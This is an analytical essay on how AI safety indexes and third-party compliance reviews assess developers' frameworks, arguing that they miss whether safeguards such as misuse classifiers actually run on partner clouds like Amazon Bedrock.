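Safeguards on a partner's cloud would fit best under risk treatment, the dimension that covers security for the model weights, protections against misuse such as filters and usage monitoring, and checks after release that the protections still work. SaferAI's description of it does not distinguish between a developer's own service and a host's. Even if it did, the scores could not reveal a missing safeguard, because the researchers assessed only what the frameworks promise. They acknowledge that companies may not keep those promises, citing xAI, which released Grok 4 without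 a model card after committing to share its evaluation results.

Anthropic's score of 34 per cent is for version 2.2 of its policy, which still had the clause on third-party environments. Removing the clause would probably not have changed the score much, because each of the 65 criteria would be worth only about 1.5 points out of 100 if all carried equal weight. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, after Anthropic had rewritten the policy.

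Amazon and Microsoft scored 18 per cent each. These scores are for the companies' frameworks, not for Bedrock or Foundry. Amazon's framework covers only models Amazon develops, so its score does not measure how safely AWS runs Claude.

METR also compared twelve companies' policies but did not score them. It lists elements the policies share, such as when companies plan to evaluate their models and what internal and external oversight they intend. Readers can use the comparison to find out what a company has promised, but not whether a cloud host carries it out.

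Checks on the Seoul commitments also don't test whether a framework covers partner clouds. SaferAI, for example, checked only whether each signatory had published a framework, and names six that had not, including Mistral and Zhipu AI.

### Grades for practice as well as promises

For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies. They received evidence on 37 indicators, from whistleblower protection to safety benchmark results, grouped into six domains, and each expert chose how to weight the indicators. A company's overall score is the average of its six domain scores, on a scale where an A is worth 4.0. Anthropic again came first, with 2.66, or a C+.

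The experts harshly criticized Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or abandoning commitments to pause. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interpreted the report as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it. But the index's main findings and its recommendations to Anthropic do not mention the clause on partner clouds, which Anthropic removed in the same rewrite as the pause commitment.

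The Future of Life Institute relied mainly on public information. It states that it cannot verify companies' claims and must assume their official reports are truthful. If Anthropic had reported that its classifiers were consistent across all clouds, the experts could not have checked. The institute also sent the companies a survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. The survey has a section on models that companies use internally, but none on models that other companies run for them.

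Even if the experts had found a serious problem on third-party clouds, Anthropic's overall grade might not have fallen far. An F on safety frameworks, where it received a B-, would have lowered its overall score to about 2.2, a C, and put it in second place, just behind OpenAI.

The index also stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026, six days before Fable 5 launched, so its grades do not reflect the data-sharing rule on Bedrock or the model's withdrawal.

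A new indicator on military use comes closest to covering hosted models. It assesses the safeguards and transparency around a company's defence work. For Anthropic, that work meant supplying Claude through partners. The experts criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab that killed many civilians. The institute also says that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was asked about the company's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. He said he did not know how the military had used the system, but that it did not cross Anthropic's red lines because a person had made the final decision.

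His answer is consistent with the court evidence that Anthropic cannot see what happens on Pentagon systems. The experts held Anthropic responsible for a deployment it could not observe, but they could do so only because journalists had reported on it. They would have had no reason to mark Anthropic down for a broken filter on Bedrock that nobody had noticed.

The table gives the results for the main developers and hosts. SaferAI also scored G42 (24 per cent), NVIDIA (16), Magic (11), Naver (10) and Cohere (8).

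| Company | SaferAI, overall | SaferAI, risk treatment | Future of Life Institute, overall | Future of Life Institute, safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 41% | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | 38% | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 27% | C | C |
| Meta | 21% | 20% | D+ | C- |
| Microsoft | 18% | 28% | Not graded | Not graded |
| Amazon | 18% | 23% | Not graded | Not graded |
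| xAI | 16% | 5% | F | D |
| Mistral | No framework | No framework | F | F |

The index's safety benchmarks have a different weakness. Filters can differ between clouds, so testing Claude through Anthropic's own interface does not show how Bedrock would handle the same prompts. Testing on each cloud as well would be fairly cheap, since it mostly requires ordinary customer accounts, and would give outsiders their first systematic comparison.

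### Points for describing the channels

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen companies on 100 disclosure indicators, each worth one point. The average was 41, down from 58 in 2024, although the researchers had made several indicators stricter. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon were in a middle group that averaged 36.

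At least eight of the indicators refer to distribution channels, the routes by which customers reach a model. The most relevant ones ask a developer to disclose:

- its five main channels
- the channels for which it has data on usage
- whether the model on the main channels is quantised, meaning that its weights are stored less precisely so that it runs more cheaply
- who may use the model on those channels, and for what purposes.

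These questions are useful for hosted models. To answer the second one, Anthropic would have to say whether it has usage data for Bedrock. The answer to the quantisation question could show whether a host runs exactly the same model as the developer, which matters because safety test results for one version may not hold for a compressed copy.

But a developer can earn all of these points even if its safeguards are missing from a partner's cloud, because none of the eight indicators covers where the safeguards run. For some indicators, a developer can earn the point by stating that it lacks the information and naming the company that has it. If a contract forbids disclosure, the developer generally gets the point for explaining that. This rule is sensible for a transparency index, because if a developer wrote that AWS held its misuse figures and that their contract barred it from publishing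 them, the public would learn more about the contract than it knows now.

Enforcement figures can be accurate and still leave out third-party clouds. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic reported 5,005 pieces of content to NCMEC, the US clearinghouse for reports of child sexual exploitation. It describes its detection tools as running on its "first-party services", so readers cannot tell what anyone detected on Amazon Bedrock, a third-party cloud service.

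*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), the first edition of the index, gave companies an average score of 59 per cent on distribution and below 50 per cent on usage policies, feedback and impact. Every developer published terms of service, but most revealed little about how they decided on releases. By 2025, how people use models after release was among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

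Wan and colleagues also found that Anthropic disclosed enough on all but two of the indicators that OpenAI did. One of the two was the policy on keeping and deleting data, which later became the most contested safeguard on third-party clouds. They assessed Claude 4 a year before Anthropic published its storage rules for Fable.

Companies could challenge their draft scores, and those that did often succeeded. On average, they clarified or corrected their answers on 19 indicators and gained about 10 points. Seven companies, including Microsoft, declined to take part. The researchers list some of the reasons without naming the companies that gave them: one did not consider itself an AI developer, another thought this kind of transparency was inappropriate for a business that sells to enterprises, and a third was too busy. The second reason is weak for cloud hosts, because their enterprise customers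 have the most use for the information.

Anthropic did not submit a report for Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), so the researchers compiled one from public sources. Of the companies they contacted, 74 per cent agreed to submit reports in 2024, but only 30 per cent did in 2025. An index that depends on voluntary answers is unlikely to reveal details of a developer's confidential agreement with a cloud host.

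### Checking a company against its own framework

In a third-party compliance review, an independent reviewer examines a company's records to check whether it follows its own safety framework. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework and how the company carries it out are good enough to control the risk. If a framework promised that every cloud would receive new classifiers within a week, a compliance reviewer would check the installation dates, while an adequacy reviewer would consider whether a week was too long.

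By May 2025, Anthropic was one of two companies that had committed to compliance reviews. Its reviews, due about once a year, cover only its procedures. The Future of Life Institute lists this commitment among the strengths of Anthropic's framework without citing the result of any review, so a developer can get credit for promising a review before outsiders know its findings. Elsewhere in the index, one expert complained that Anthropic had "no independent audit" of its safety evaluations.

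A compliance reviewer can check only what the framework requires. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, a reviewer could have asked for the required document on third-party environments, checked that it covered each host, and confirmed that the right people had approved it before launch. Version 3.4 does not require such a document, so Anthropic could pass a review without one.

Whether an assessment covers third-party clouds can depend on how the reviewer interprets a framework's general wording. Homewood and colleagues say a reviewer can apply the framework as written, turn it into specific controls and check each one, or turn it into processes and judge how mature they are. A reviewer using specific controls would have to decide what Anthropic's duty to document safeguards for "all publicly deployed models" requires. One reviewer might require evidence from every cloud, while another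 might accept a general description of the classifiers. Both could report full compliance, so readers would need to see the list of controls to know whether the result included Bedrock.

### What a reviewer would need from a host

Homewood and colleagues divide the information a reviewer could use into four categories. Their paper is about the developer's own records and staff, but the same categories can apply to a host, as in the table.

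| Kind of information | What the developer could supply | What the reviewer would need from the host |
|---|---|---|
| Structural: how the organisation intends to govern itself | The framework and a list of who is responsible for it | The safety clauses of the agreement, and the name of the team responsible for them |
| Procedural: how it puts its policies into effect | Instructions for releasing a new classifier | Instructions for installing it and for handling alerts |
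| Operational: what staff actually do | Interviews with safety staff | Interviews with the employees who review flagged traffic |
| Technical: what the systems do | The classifier's code and test results | Installation logs, the version now running, and permission to send test prompts |

Suppose Anthropic finishes a new classifier on March 3 and sends it to AWS the same day. A reviewer who saw only Anthropic's records would conclude that it had acted promptly. AWS's logs might show that the classifier didn't start running on Bedrock until March 20, or that it ran only in some regions. Anthropic would need AWS's consent to let the reviewer inspect those logs, preferably as a right written into their agreement.

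Homewood and colleagues propose three levels of review. The minimalist version uses only structural information, so it would show what the agreement with a host required but not what the host did. The middle version adds procedures and staff interviews. Only the comprehensive version includes the operational and technical evidence that could show whether a safeguard was running.

Hosts have reasonable grounds for caution, because a reviewer who knew the weak points of both AWS's and Anthropic's systems would be an attractive target for attackers. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They suggest precautions such as recording every file a reviewer opens and keeping the most sensitive documents in a supervised room. They also note that outside firms already review the security of cloud services.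 A host could ask one of those firms to check a developer's safeguards too, which would avoid giving another organisation access to its systems.

An annual review may be too infrequent for models hosted on third-party clouds. AWS took over the review of Fable traffic from Anthropic less than three months after the model launched, so a yearly check could have missed the period when Anthropic did it. Homewood and colleagues also consider reviews triggered by specific events. For hosted models, those events could include a launch on a new cloud or a change in which company monitors the traffic.

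A review also needs consequences. Under the more demanding versions in the paper, a company would delay certain actions until it complied in key areas. A developer could apply this to each host separately, keeping its next model off a cloud until the reviewer confirmed that the missing safeguard was running there.
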